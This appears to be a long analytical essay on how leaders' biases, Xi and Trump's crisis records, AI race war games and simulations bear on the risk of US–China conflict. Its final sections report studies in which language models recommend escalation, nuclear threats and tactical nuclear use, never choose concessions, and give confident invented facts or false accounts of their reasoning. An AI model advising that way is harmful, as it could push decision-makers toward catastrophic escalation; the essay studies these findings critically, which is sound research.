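The philosopher Joshua Knobe demonstrated the intentionality bias with a story about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme and doesn't care how it affects the environment. If the programme harms the environment, most people say the chairman harmed it intentionally, but if the programme helps the environment, few say the chairman intended to help.

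Groups in the experiments were just as biased as individuals, and neither having a hierarchy nor deciding as equals reduced the biases significantly. Diverse groups did about as well as more uniform ones but were slightly more likely to disagree. In Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Joshua Kertzer applied the results to Ukraine, where setbacks seemed to be making Putin more willing to take military risks. Kertzer did not expect group discussion to restrain Putin much.

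The result makes sense because discussion cancels errors only if they point in different directions. If five advisers all overrate their country's chances by about ten percentage points, their average will also be about ten points too high. But these groups existed only for the experiment. A real government has analysts who know things the leader doesn't, and they can correct factual mistakes even if they share the leader's biases.

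The choice of advisers still matters. Kertzer (2022) presented research on 2,881 foreign policy deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The researchers used machine learning to estimate how hawkish each of 1,073 participants was. They argue that advisers' attitudes toward using force shaped what the United States did. But presidents choose their advisers, so it is hard to separate an adviser's influence from the president's own leanings.

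### Seeming mad on purpose

A sane leader has trouble credibly threatening a nuclear power, since carrying out the threat could be suicidal. A leader who seems mad might be easier to believe. Richard Nixon called this idea the madman theory. In October 1969 he secretly put American nuclear forces on alert, hoping to frighten the Soviet Union into pressing North Vietnam to make peace, but no such pressure ended the war.

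The political scientist Roseanne McManus has tested whether a reputation for madness helps leaders. In a 2019 article that discussed Hitler, Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi, she argued that it helps most when a leader seems fanatical about a single issue, because a rival may give way on that issue. Leaders who seem irrational about everything do worse, she argued. Her 2021 statistical study found that such a reputation harms general deterrence and sometimes hurts leaders in crises, though it can help under certain conditions.

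The inequality may explain why the tactic backfires. Successful coercion combines a threat with a promise to stop if the rival gives way. A rival may believe a madman's threat but has no reason to trust his promise. The rival's *V* falls because giving way no longer keeps it safe, and attacking first may look better. Genuine irrationality is more convincing than pretense, but a leader who can't weigh consequences might also start a war that one who is only pretending would avoid.

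### Heads of state and laboratory subjects

Most of these experiments had nothing to do with war, and most participants had never held power. Experience can reduce some biases. Veteran traders of sports memorabilia, for example, put little extra value on items just because they own them. But professional financial analysts were as overconfident about their own field as students were. Leaders also have much less chance than traders to unlearn their mistakes, because traders make hundreds of similar deals and few leaders have faced even one nuclear crisis.

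Biases can also offset one another. When Harvard University added new health plans, existing employees tended to keep their old ones regardless of the new plans' advantages. The same preference for the status quo would usually favour keeping an existing peace. Kahneman and Renshon note that leaders can be too optimistic about negotiations as well as about war. They also say that psychology can neither confidently predict what a national leader will do nor fully explain past decisions. The hawkish biases are better treated as grounds for checking a leader's reasoning than as quantities to add together.

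### Applying the findings to AI

None of these experiments involved AI, so the links in the table are inferences. RAND's exercises on how to respond to an AGI are the closest thing to a test of them.

| Mechanism | Effect on the inequality | How it could arise over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Raises *p* | A government trusts cyberweapons it has never used in a war |
| Discounting of harm | Lowers *c* | Officials assume that sabotage will stay secret or go unanswered |
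| Reading acts as hostile | Lowers *V* | A government takes a commercial data centre for a bid for domination |
| Fear of loss | Makes a gamble look better than a poor peace | A leader who is used to being ahead sees a rival catch up |
| Concern for reputation | Lowers the value of backing down | A leader who has promised to win the race can't accept a joint limit |
| Sense of power | Raises *p* and may lower *V* | A breakthrough makes the leading country bolder and more suspicious |

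These errors are easier to make with AI because its power is so hard to measure. A government's overconfidence about winning the technological race could still keep the peace, since it raises *V*. The danger would come when the government lost that confidence but still believed it could win a war.

The race narrative may affect where leaders place their reference point. If a U.S. president comes to believe the country is due outright victory in AI, even parity will feel like a loss, as in the second row of the earlier table. China could quickly come to regard each gain on the United States as its own, and see a new chip restriction as an attempt to take that gain away. Both governments would then feel they were losing.

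The claim that superintelligence will let one country rule the others can also lead to an error that Kahneman and Renshon call pseudo-certainty. People focus on what would be certain at a later stage and neglect the chance that this stage will never come. When Israel debated returning the Sinai peninsula to Egypt in the 1970s, hawks stressed how valuable the territory would be in another war. They gave too little weight to the chance that returning it would prevent one. Israel returned it, and decades of peace followed.

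Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival has a 50% chance of building superintelligence first, and a 20% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage if it does. The chance of domination is then 10%. That is frightening, but it makes a much weaker case for war than certain domination would, and an adviser who starts with "once they have a decisive advantage" implies that domination is certain.

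Time pressure could make all this worse. In another experiment, Americans who had to answer questions about a future Taiwan crisis under time pressure were more likely to see China as a serious threat and its intentions as aggressive. If AI speeds up weapons and leaves leaders less time to decide, it may also lead each side to see the other as more hostile.

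## Xi and Trump under pressure

Xi and Trump have both been more careful with opponents who could hurt them. Xi has pushed weaker neighbours hard but has mostly avoided fights with the United States that he wasn't ready for. Trump has used force against Iran and Venezuela, but he settled with China twice in 2025 after it threatened American factories. This record suggests that neither man would lightly start a war with the other. But both have acted more aggressively when they felt strong, which is worrying because each now seems to think he has the better position.

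### Judging leaders from a distance

The American Psychiatric Association tells its members not to diagnose public figures they haven't examined. Political scientists rely instead on leaders' public statements, their behavior in similar situations, and the accounts of people who have dealt with them.

A computer can code dozens of speeches by the same rules, but Chinese leaders seldom speak only for themselves. They use *tifa*, set phrases with agreed political meanings, to announce collective assessments and new policies, according to researchers at RAND. A speech by Xi may therefore show what the leadership has agreed on, whatever he privately thinks. Trump speaks much more freely, but he can contradict himself within a day.

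A leader's actions are better evidence than his words, because acting has greater consequences. But a leader faces few serious crises, and much changes between them. Xi held back in his first trade war with Trump and retaliated in the second, but by then China had acquired new economic weapons.

Former officials know things the public never learns, but they worked for one side and often learned what the other leader did without learning why. Czin, who worked on China at the CIA and the National Security Council, often writes that Xi "likely" had a certain motive, and such claims are best read as inferences. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *The Looking Glass* (2022), Beijing's secrecy leads outsiders to emphasise official ideology, which is easy to find but doesn't determine what leaders will do.

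### What Xi's speeches suggest

Researchers use operational code analysis to try to infer a leader's basic beliefs about politics from what the leader says. The method has ten standard questions, including whether the political world is friendly or hostile and how much control a leader can have over events. Researchers estimate the leader's answers with software that classifies the verbs in a speech. The score for control runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of actions that the speaker attributes to his own side.

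*Prospect theory, operational code analysis, and risk-taking behaviour* (Feng and He, 2018) applies the method to the Chinese foreign ministry's English translations of 73 of Xi's foreign policy speeches.

| Period | Speeches | Xi's control score compared with 2008–12 |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–12, before he led China | 26 | Baseline |
| 2013 | 10 | 0.07 higher (not statistically significant) |
| 2014 | 21 | 0.11 higher |
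| 2015 | 16 | 0.08 higher |

Feng and He combine these scores with prospect theory. They predict that a leader who feels in control will see himself as ahead and avoid risk, while one who feels he is losing control will take risks. They test this on two crises in 2014. In May, a Chinese state oil company placed a drilling rig in waters that Vietnam also claims, which led to confrontations at sea and anti-Chinese riots. China withdrew the rig in July, a month early. In August, according to the United States, a Chinese fighter passed within 50 to 100 feet of an American patrol plane. China protested and then negotiated rules for such encounters.

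President Hu Jintao's score fell from 0.28 in 2011 to 0.14 in 2012, the year China took a hard line against the Philippines and Japan. Feng and He conclude that Chinese leaders accommodate when they are confident and escalate when rivals at home or abroad corner them.

The scores are too crude to support that conclusion. A vice president who becomes head of state has more to announce on his country's behalf, so Xi's score might have risen even if his beliefs had stayed the same. The 2014 average also includes speeches from after both crises, when success may have made him more confident. Hu's scores come from only 16 speeches. Feng and He call their argument a "plausibility probe", and they don't try to explain why China started either crisis. That omission matters because China began building its artificial islands in the South China Sea the same year.

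A similar study, *An Operational Code Analysis of China’s National Defense White Papers* (2018), covers official defence papers from 1998 to 2015 and finds that those issued under Xi describe a less friendly political world. Since committees write white papers, the finding is evidence about the leadership as a whole.

### What Xi has done

Czin holds almost the opposite view, that Xi presses his advantage when he feels strong and grows more careful when he feels constrained. His main example of Xi pressing his advantage is the island-building. China moved so fast that the other claimants had no time to work out a response, yet Xi kept meeting President Obama, signed the Paris climate agreement and avoided a full-blown crisis with Washington.

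Xi had few good options in the first trade war, in 2018. Trump's tariffs caught him unprepared, and Czin sums up the Chinese approach as "no concessions; no escalation". China's own tariffs did less harm because it bought much less from the United States than it sold there. Xi eventually made concessions in the 2020 trade deal, which MERICS, a German think tank on China, calls a major deal with promises of large purchases and structural reforms. When Biden restricted chip sales in October 2022, Xi again did little and went ahead with their meeting the following month.

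The military record is harder to interpret. In June 2020 Chinese and Indian soldiers fought hand to hand on their disputed Himalayan border, and 20 Indians and at least four Chinese died. Sending troops forward against a nuclear-armed neighbour was risky, but neither side used guns, and outsiders don't know how closely Xi directed the advance.

Xi's response to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 looks more like a choice. Beijing had only complained when an earlier Speaker, Newt Gingrich, visited in 1997 and when an American cabinet member visited in 2020. After Pelosi's visit, China fired missiles into the sea around the island. Czin thinks Xi saw a chance to make a larger military presence there normal, much as he had in the South China Sea. The launches came two months before a Party congress, which weakens the common view that Xi avoids trouble ahead of one.

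Xi had prepared before he fought back against Trump's tariffs in 2025. According to China Leadership Monitor, Chinese leaders most likely had a comprehensive contingency plan for a new trade war, and Hass, in *China Projects Confidence in the Face of Trump’s Tariff Storm*, describes more than five years of work to make China harder to hurt. The mineral controls of October 2025 came only ten days after the American blacklist rule that supposedly provoked them, but Czin says they must have taken months to plan.

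| Episode | Xi's apparent position | China's response | Whose account fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil rig, 2014 | Confident | Withdrew early | Feng and He |
| Trade war, 2018–20 | Unprepared | Held back, then made concessions | Czin |
| Pelosi's visit, 2022 | Secure at home | Large military exercises | Czin |
| Chip controls, 2022 | Few countermeasures | Did little at first | Czin |
| Tariffs, April 2025 | Under attack but prepared | Matched them and restricted rare earths | Unclear |
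| Mineral controls, October 2025 | Confident | Escalated just before a summit | Czin |

Czin's account matches the events better, but he wrote after all of them and could fit his account to them. Feng and He published before most of them, so the later cases are a fairer test of their theory. Feng and He also define risk as the chance of military conflict, which the trade disputes barely involved. The table gives only modest support to the idea that a cornered Xi would turn cautious in a military crisis.

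Other scholars see more appetite for risk in Xi. Stevens (2025) calls China's foreign policy revanchist, meaning that it aims to recover what the country has lost, in *A Revanchist Chinese Foreign Policy, with Xi Jinping's Politics in Command*. That aim is compatible with patience. Xi seems willing to take risks when he has prepared and expects the other side to have no good response.

Xi's stress on predictability in 2026 fits this description, since calm gives China time to prepare. In May he got Trump to accept "constructive strategic stability" as the name for the relationship, according to the Brookings paper on Beijing's caution towards Trump. He had tried since 2012 to get American presidents to accept similar slogans, and failed. Czin thinks Xi's belief that America is declining may restrain him more than anything else.

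### Whether isolation changes the estimate

Xi's purges have made officials less likely to tell him unwelcome things. Zhao argues in *Chinese Foreign Policy Under Xi* that concentrated power has already left Xi prone to mistakes. The effect of flattery on his appetite for risk depends on how he responds to confidence. If confidence makes him press harder, flattery makes him more dangerous. But Feng and He think confidence makes him accommodating in a crisis, in which case flattery would calm him until events proved the flatterers wrong.

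Fear can also produce inaction. Brookings notes that officials avoid proposing anything that might put them out of step with Xi, which makes bold diplomacy less likely. This caution probably makes bold plans for coercion less likely too, unless Xi asks for them.

Czin worries more about the years after the 2027 congress, when many of Xi's old associates are likely to retire. Their replacements will lack long ties to him and may compete for his favour by sounding tough, which could lead them to recommend more risk together than any of them would alone. Xi might discount advice from younger, less experienced people. The historian Joseph Torigian, in the Wilson Center's *Xi Jinping and Ideology*, thinks radical ventures may tempt Xi more the longer he stays in office and the more propaganda magnifies his stature.

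Officials who want to please Xi would probably keep telling him that China is catching up in AI, which would support his patience for now. But an American breakthrough that nobody could hide would look to him like a sudden shift in power, the most dangerous kind. Xi's isolation therefore seems a good reason to be less sure of any estimate of him, and to worry more about surprises than about his present mood.

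### Trump's threats and Trump's wars

Trump has never shared Washington's settled hostility to China. *Three Potential Pitfalls of Trump's Approach to China* (Wyne, 2025) suggests that he may be the most prominent dissenter from a consensus his first administration helped to create. His conflicts with Beijing have mostly been about trade, and in 2025 he repeatedly made large threats and then settled. In May he cut the tariffs he had imposed in April, and he never imposed the extra 100% tariff he threatened in October.

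Trump treated North Korea in much the same way. In August 2017 he threatened it with "fire and fury", and within a year he shook hands with Kim Jong Un.

Elsewhere Trump has carried out his threats. In June 2025 he bombed Iran's nuclear sites, two days after the White House said he would decide within two weeks. In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and later that year the United States fought a larger war with Iran. According to the Brookings paper, the war caused a global energy shock and drew aircraft carriers and missile defences away from East Asia.

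Iran and Venezuela had no nuclear weapons and no leverage over American factories. An opponent's power to retaliate explains Trump's choices at least as well as a love of deals does. The June 2025 bombing of Iran is relevant to AI because it was a preventive attack on a rival's technology programme while talks were still open. China can do far more damage in return, which would give Trump much stronger reasons not to attack its data centres, but Beijing can't safely assume that he won't strike while negotiating.

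Trump has sounded reluctant to defend Taiwan, questioning whether Americans should travel 9,500 miles to fight a war over it. At the Beijing summit in May, Xi warned that mishandling the issue could lead to "clashes and even conflicts", according to Reader Supported News' *A Checkers Player Meets a Three-Dimensional-Chess Master*. Trump later said he gave no answer when Xi asked whether he would send troops to defend the island. American presidents have long kept their intentions about Taiwan vague, but the danger now is that Xi will take the vagueness to mean that Trump would not defend it.

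### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

Trump went back and forth on AI in autumn 2026, so his statements don't show a simple change of mind. He had already talked about limits that spring. On the flight home from Beijing in May, he said he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). Asked what kind, he said "standard" ones.

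On 13 September, Trump warned against slowing AI down but didn't oppose having some guardrails, Duster (2026) reported for NPR in *Trump warns against slowing down AI*. The next day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He also said only China was happy about the campaign against AI.

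Ten days later, at the White House, Xi called for AI to stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump's tone softened after the midterm elections of 3 November, and on 9 November Reuters published *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi asked for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But the next day he spoke of "joint guardrails" with Xi.

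Trump's circumstances partly explain what he said about AI risk. His "hoax" posts came two days after the head of Anthropic called for slower development, and targeted American executives who wanted regulation. Basu (2026) argues in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own achievement and the warnings as an attempt to deny him his place in history. ABC News reported that AI had also become a political liability before the elections. Once they were over and another summit was close, he had less to lose by admitting some risk.

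Throughout, Trump opposed slowing down and disliked rules written by other people. Guardrails that he and Xi agree on personally fit both preferences, since they leave control with the two leaders. His government was also less relaxed than his posts suggested. It had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and during the "hoax" posts Trump boasted of stopping the company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

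So "joint guardrails" is weak evidence that Trump now fears AI, though it is better evidence that he would sign an agreement. If China took the lead, a leader who regards the AI boom as his legacy might still take it as a personal loss and react badly.

### What each side learned in 2025

Czin says American veterans of the first trade war had learned that China would respond with restraint and look for a way out, and Washington went into the 2025 clash expecting the same. That was a fair reading of 2018, but China's restraint then reflected a temporary weakness, and Beijing had spent the years since making sure it would not be in that position again.

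Beijing may now be making the same mistake about Trump. IP Quarterly's *Indo-Pacific Watch* argues that Chinese leaders are betting that they and their people can endure more escalation and pain than the American public, and that Trump will back down if China holds firm. Perry World House finds that Beijing came to see occasional coercion as a bearable way to reach stability and negotiations. It adds that China could become overconfident, as it has before.

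Trump and his officials learned that China could shut down American production lines, and they spent the following months seeking an accommodation. Czin thinks Beijing read their concessions on technology and Taiwan as proof of its strength, and that this encouraged it to impose the far wider controls of October. When Trump then kept the summit on track, Beijing took that as further proof.

Both sides seem to have learned that neither can dominate economic escalation. The Brookings paper uses a definition from Daleep Singh, a former White House official, under which a country can dominate only if it supplies something its rival can't quickly replace and can also neutralise or tolerate the rival's retaliation. Singh thinks neither country meets both conditions, though that could change as each reduces its dependence on the other.

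### A relationship between two people

Trump and Xi held hands and briefly hugged in Shenzhen, where Trump praised their "very special relationship", as Ng reported. Xi said they must "manage differences". Trump has shown more warmth than Xi. During the May visit, Trump praised Xi whenever reporters were present, and Xi hardly changed expression, according to Brookings. While Trump was still flying home, Beijing announced a visit by Vladimir Putin. It also publicly rejected Trump's talk of the two countries as a "G2".

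Xi and Trump probably each think the other needs him more. *In Beijing, Trump Easily Holds the Winning Hand* (Snyder, 2026) said both would almost certainly believe they had all the leverage, though Snyder thought Xi was wrong. Such beliefs make a bargain harder to reach, because neither man sees why he should concede much.

Personal contact between Trump and Xi still has some use. After the May summit, Trump said he had raised cyberattacks and Xi had responded by bringing up American attacks on China. "What they do, we do too," Trump told reporters, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. A president who admits that both countries hack each other may be less likely to treat the next intrusion as an outrage.

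But often only one side reports an understanding between the leaders. China announced an AI dialogue after the May summit, while the United States issued no similar statement at the time. In September the White House said the two men had agreed on the term "super intelligence", as CBS News reported, but Beijing said only that it respected the change. Such differences do little harm when they concern a name, but could do a great deal in a dispute over what the two men had promised about military AI.

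Beijing knows that Trump can quickly turn against China. In early 2020 he celebrated the trade deal, but within months he was blaming China for the pandemic and for spoiling his re-election. According to Brookings, Chinese officials want frequent meetings partly because they think Trump is less likely to reverse himself again if he is closely involved. This approach makes the calm between the two countries depend even more on him.

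Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his relationship with Xi could end sooner. Trump is 80 and Xi is 73. At ordinary death rates for men of those ages, roughly 6% and 3% a year, the chance that at least one of them dies within two years is about one in six. Good medical care lowers that chance, but a disabling illness could also end the relationship. Xi has no obvious successor. Czin also expects Xi to hold back until after the 2028 elections in Taiwan and the United States, and thinks the reasons for restraint may weaken then.

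### Telling disposition from circumstance

Suppose Beijing considers two theories about Trump equally likely: that he backs down whenever anyone resists, or that he backs down only when an opponent can badly hurt the United States. Both theories predict his retreats in 2025, so Beijing has to choose between them using other evidence, such as his use of force against Venezuela and Iran. If, hypothetically, he had a 20% chance of using force against countries like these under the first theory and a 60% chance under the second, Beijing should now consider the second theory three times as likely as the first. Chinese officials who cite only the trade war are leaving out the most informative cases.

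Trump's motives would be easier to judge if American companies found other sources of magnets. Keeping the truce after that would suggest that he really prefers peace with China, while renewing tariffs would suggest that dependence on Chinese magnets had been holding him back. If the truce survived under his successor, that would suggest it depends less on Trump's personality than it now seems to.

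The most useful case for studying Xi would be a serious setback he hadn't prepared for, such as a collapse in exports or a sudden American lead in AI. Czin's account predicts that he would be cautious, while Feng and He's predicts that he would gamble. Researchers could score his speeches before the outcome was known, which would avoid mixing speeches from before and after a crisis. Feng and He expect the control score to fall if Xi turns to risky policies to shore up his authority.

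Even good evidence about Xi's conduct may not reveal his convictions. *Chinese Politics Since Hu Jintao* (2023) describes a long struggle between reformers and conservatives in the Party and finds it unclear whether Xi believed in the conservative cause from early on or joined the winning side. Records of his private meetings might settle the question, but the Party is unlikely to release them while he is alive. Until then, the best evidence of a leader's convictions will be acts that his circumstances discourage, such as Xi making concessions to a weak neighbour he could easily defeat, or Trump starting a dispute with China while American factories still need its magnets.

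## What crisis games and simulations show

In a crisis simulation in the 2010s about a maritime dispute between China and the Philippines, the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from the disputed area, expecting this to reassure Beijing. Instead, it alarmed the Chinese players, who thought the carrier was now ideally placed to launch attacks because it would be harder to hit. The simulation was held behind closed doors with US military funding. Michael Swaine, who helped organise it, recounts the episode in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (2026).

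The Chinese players had some reason for their fear, because a carrier that moves back may be withdrawing or preparing to fight, and its position alone doesn't show which. The same problem could arise with AI. If Washington spread its AI work over several protected data centres to make an attack less tempting, Beijing might conclude that Washington expected a war or was planning one.

### What a game can reveal

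In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) write that researchers use war games to study how people judge and decide under pressure. They need games because no two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, so there are no real cases to examine. A game can show which intelligence players ignore, whether working in a team makes them more aggressive, and which paths lead into or out of a war. Panda and Reddie consider the discussion afterwards essential because that is when players explain their reasoning. In Swaine's simulation, for example, a record of the moves alone would not have shown how the Chinese players interpreted the carrier's movements.

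Games sometimes change minds in government. Proud Prophet, a 1983 American game, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange that shocked its participants. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the game helped shift US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

A game can't show how likely war is, because it usually starts with a crisis and most years don't have one. If half the runs of a game end in war, and a crisis like the one in the game has a 2% chance of happening each year, then the yearly chance of war from such a crisis is 1%. Even the 50% figure is doubtful, because players suffer no real losses in a war. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, add that games give players a strong bias towards action, and that most games have too few runs to support statistical claims. Even a game that leads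 to war 45% of the time has a 5% chance of five peaceful runs in a row.

### Games about the AI race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build AI that would transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play governments, normally the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Most games had eight to 12 players.

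Each turn represents two years. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which it describes in its own words, and divides its research effort among AI projects. It can keep either secret. The teams commit to their moves at the same time, and a facilitator then uses dice and scores for each team's military, cyber and diplomatic strength to decide what happens.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in "quite a few games" the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing first, but they give no count. The summary of an earlier version, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), makes such attacks sound more common, with races "often" ending in military action by the loser. But an attack could be a hacking operation, and in the published paper's example, China and Tencent jointly tried to halt or steal Alphabet's research. Players used nuclear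 weapons in only a few games.

These results seem to conflict with Burdette and Demelash's judgement that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The game's rules may explain the difference. Teams often completed their transformative AI on the last turn, so a winner had little chance to fight for its monopoly. The game also counted military and cyber power towards victory, which gave players a reason to build up both.

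In about a third of the most recent games, the Chinese side invaded Taiwan and seized TSMC's factories to get computing power. This set Western AI companies back significantly. In general, disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it and made the other players more suspicious. The timing of China's real military exercises around Taiwan offers little evidence that a desire for computing power motivates them.

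Teams rarely agreed to slow down. When two sides reached an agreement, the facilitator asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. Facilitators offered almost every team that was about to deploy its transformative AI the chance to wait because of safety concerns. No team took it, although many players were already worried about AI safety before the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also observed that building up cyber power caused more instability than building up armies, perhaps because teams could do it in secret.

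The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the outcomes and co-wrote the paper, so their expectations could easily have shaped what they saw, as they acknowledge. They completed a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, though eight were entirely online. The mostly Western players were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. I'd treat the invasions of Taiwan as evidence of what Western AI specialists expect from Beijing rather than as evidence about Beijing itself.

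RAND takes a narrower approach in its Day After AGI exercises, in which participants play the senior officials who advise the president on national security. Their staffs present possible responses to an AI crisis, and the group recommends one. In the exercise that Predd and colleagues describe, participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Officials in a real crisis could therefore disagree about how urgently to act just because they define AGI differently.

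### When a rival's AI is a mystery

Outsiders know little about either country's military AI, so it matters whether such ignorance makes people more aggressive. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes an experiment in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. They played Green State, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, was in a maritime dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple State. The players were split into two groups that faced the same scenario, except that only one group received an estimate of how much AI Purple State used.

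In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 covering diplomacy, information, economic pressure and military force. The organisers had scripted Purple State to keep escalating. It later struck Orange State's bases, and then Green State's airfields and early-warning radars.

CSIS found no significant difference between the two groups' first responses. More than 60% of players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, and nobody relied on military force alone. This counts against the idea that AI makes people escalate as soon as it enters a crisis. But 29 players are too few to rule out a fairly large effect. If the groups were about equal in size, the experiment would more likely than not have missed a real difference of 30 percentage points.

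The players' discussions were more revealing than their choices. Those who didn't know about Purple State's AI put more effort into talking to the country's leaders. Both groups wanted more surveillance of Purple State but worried that it might be taken as hostile, and the group that knew about the AI feared that automated warning systems would misinterpret it this way. CSIS thinks this is unlikely, because an algorithm that learned from past events would have been trained on many surveillance flights and very few wars. But the same training could also lead it to miss a real attack.

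CSIS sees more danger once conventional fighting has begun. Each side would then want to disable the other's computer networks, and a government that suddenly lost its networks might assume that a nuclear strike was coming.

### How AI could change the time leaders have

AI can affect a crisis without controlling any weapons. Officials could use it to interpret warnings, predict a rival's actions and draft options for a president. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that AI could analyse early-warning data faster and more fully than people can, which would give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis.

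How much time AI gives a president to respond to a missile warning depends on how the rival uses AI. Suppose missiles will arrive in 30 minutes and analysts need 15 to assess the warning. An AI system that assesses it in five minutes gives the president 25 minutes instead of 15. But if the rival's AI helps hide the launch until the missiles are 15 minutes away, the president has only ten minutes, fewer than before either side used AI. Less time could also make leaders more suspicious, as it did in the experiment in which Americans answered questions about Taiwan under time pressure.

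Responding quickly is also dangerous if the warning is wrong. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real American attack would be far larger and did not recommend retaliation. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* expresses doubt that anyone can know whether an AI system would have reached the same conclusion, since Soviet doctrine called for a quick response.

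The chance that an attack alarm is real depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. A warning system might detect 99% of real attacks and have a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in a given period. If the chance of an attack in a calm period is one in 10,000, an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack might be 10%, the same alarm has about a 92% chance of being real. A leader who overestimates the rival's hostility will therefore put too much trust in the alarm.

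Language models' wrong answers can also sound as confident as their right ones. League and Dawson warned in War on the Rocks that models produce invented facts, contradictory answers and false accounts of their reasoning, and that their answers change when a question is reworded. A president with ten minutes to decide has little chance of catching such errors. A model that overstated the country's chance of winning could do the same damage as a hawkish general while appearing neutral.

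Models could help before a crisis or during a slower one. Panda and Reddie suggest using them to help players think through how an adversary might respond. The American team in Swaine's simulation could have asked a model for every way Beijing might interpret the carrier's movement. Even one frightening interpretation might have led the team to explain the move before making it.

### Models and people in a Taiwan crisis

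The best-known comparison between people and AI models began with a game at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Its sessions ran from August 2023 to November 2024, according to the archive entry *AI GONE AWRY Game* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas). Participants from government, the armed forces, industry and universities had to decide how to use a new AI tool as tension over Taiwan grew. The players' briefing (Hoover Institution, 2023) set the fictional crisis in 2026.

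*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with national security experts in this crisis. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes its finding that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" than the experts'. The responses also changed significantly with the scenario. The models tested are now several generations old. The result had a precedent. Earlier American attempts to replace human players with computer models made war games more "rational" but increased nuclear use.

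A smaller game suggests the opposite. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), a human team and an AI team each played the US National Security Council. The human team chose not to use force to defend the islands of Kinmen and Matsu, but it escorted ships through China's blockade and told Beijing that its attack on an American satellite was an act of war. China backed down in that game. The AI team was more cautious, and in its game China invaded Taiwan.

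A pair of games proves very little, but it shows why counting aggressive moves is a poor way to measure bad advice. A firm response may deter an invasion that a mild one might encourage. Testers who reward models only for restraint could end up with models that recommend backing down when leaders shouldn't.

### Tests of older models

The think tank CSIS, with the company Scale AI, tested how AI models would advise governments in foreign policy crises. Its benchmark presents choices about escalation, intervention, cooperation and crisis management, and has produced 66,473 data points. Qwen2, a Chinese model, chose to escalate almost 45% of the time, according to CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*. Two American models, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did so about as often, followed by the Chinese model DeepSeek. Some models recommended escalation more often to the United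 States, France and Britain than to Russia or China.

The 45% is hard to judge without knowing what people would have chosen and how many options there were. A model choosing at random would escalate half the time if one of two options was escalatory, and a third of the time if one of three was.

In a follow-up on nuclear decisions, CSIS compared seven American and Chinese models. The models could recommend using nuclear weapons or only threatening to use them. DeepSeek recommended using them more than 10% of the time. DeepSeek and Qwen recommended nuclear threats in about 20% of cases, more than any other model, and were also the most likely to advise states to acquire nuclear weapons.

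CSIS presents escalation mainly as a problem with Chinese models. The nuclear results support that view, but the benchmark doesn't, because two American models, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did about as badly as Qwen2. All three models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the models that either government might consult today.

### Nuclear crises between newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games across seven scenarios, including a struggle over resources, a threat to a regime's survival and the fear of a first strike. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. It chose from 30 options, ranging from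 complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models were given descriptions of the options without numbers ranking them.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table shows how often each model used them or escalated further.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
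| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once, and GPT-5.2 never did. Two of GPT-5.2's already severe nuclear moves still became all-out attacks, because the game sometimes replaced a model's action with a more extreme one to imitate accidents. Only the side whose action was replaced was told it was an accident.

Eight of the 30 options involved some concession, but no model ever chose one, even when losing badly. Opponents reduced their level of force after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

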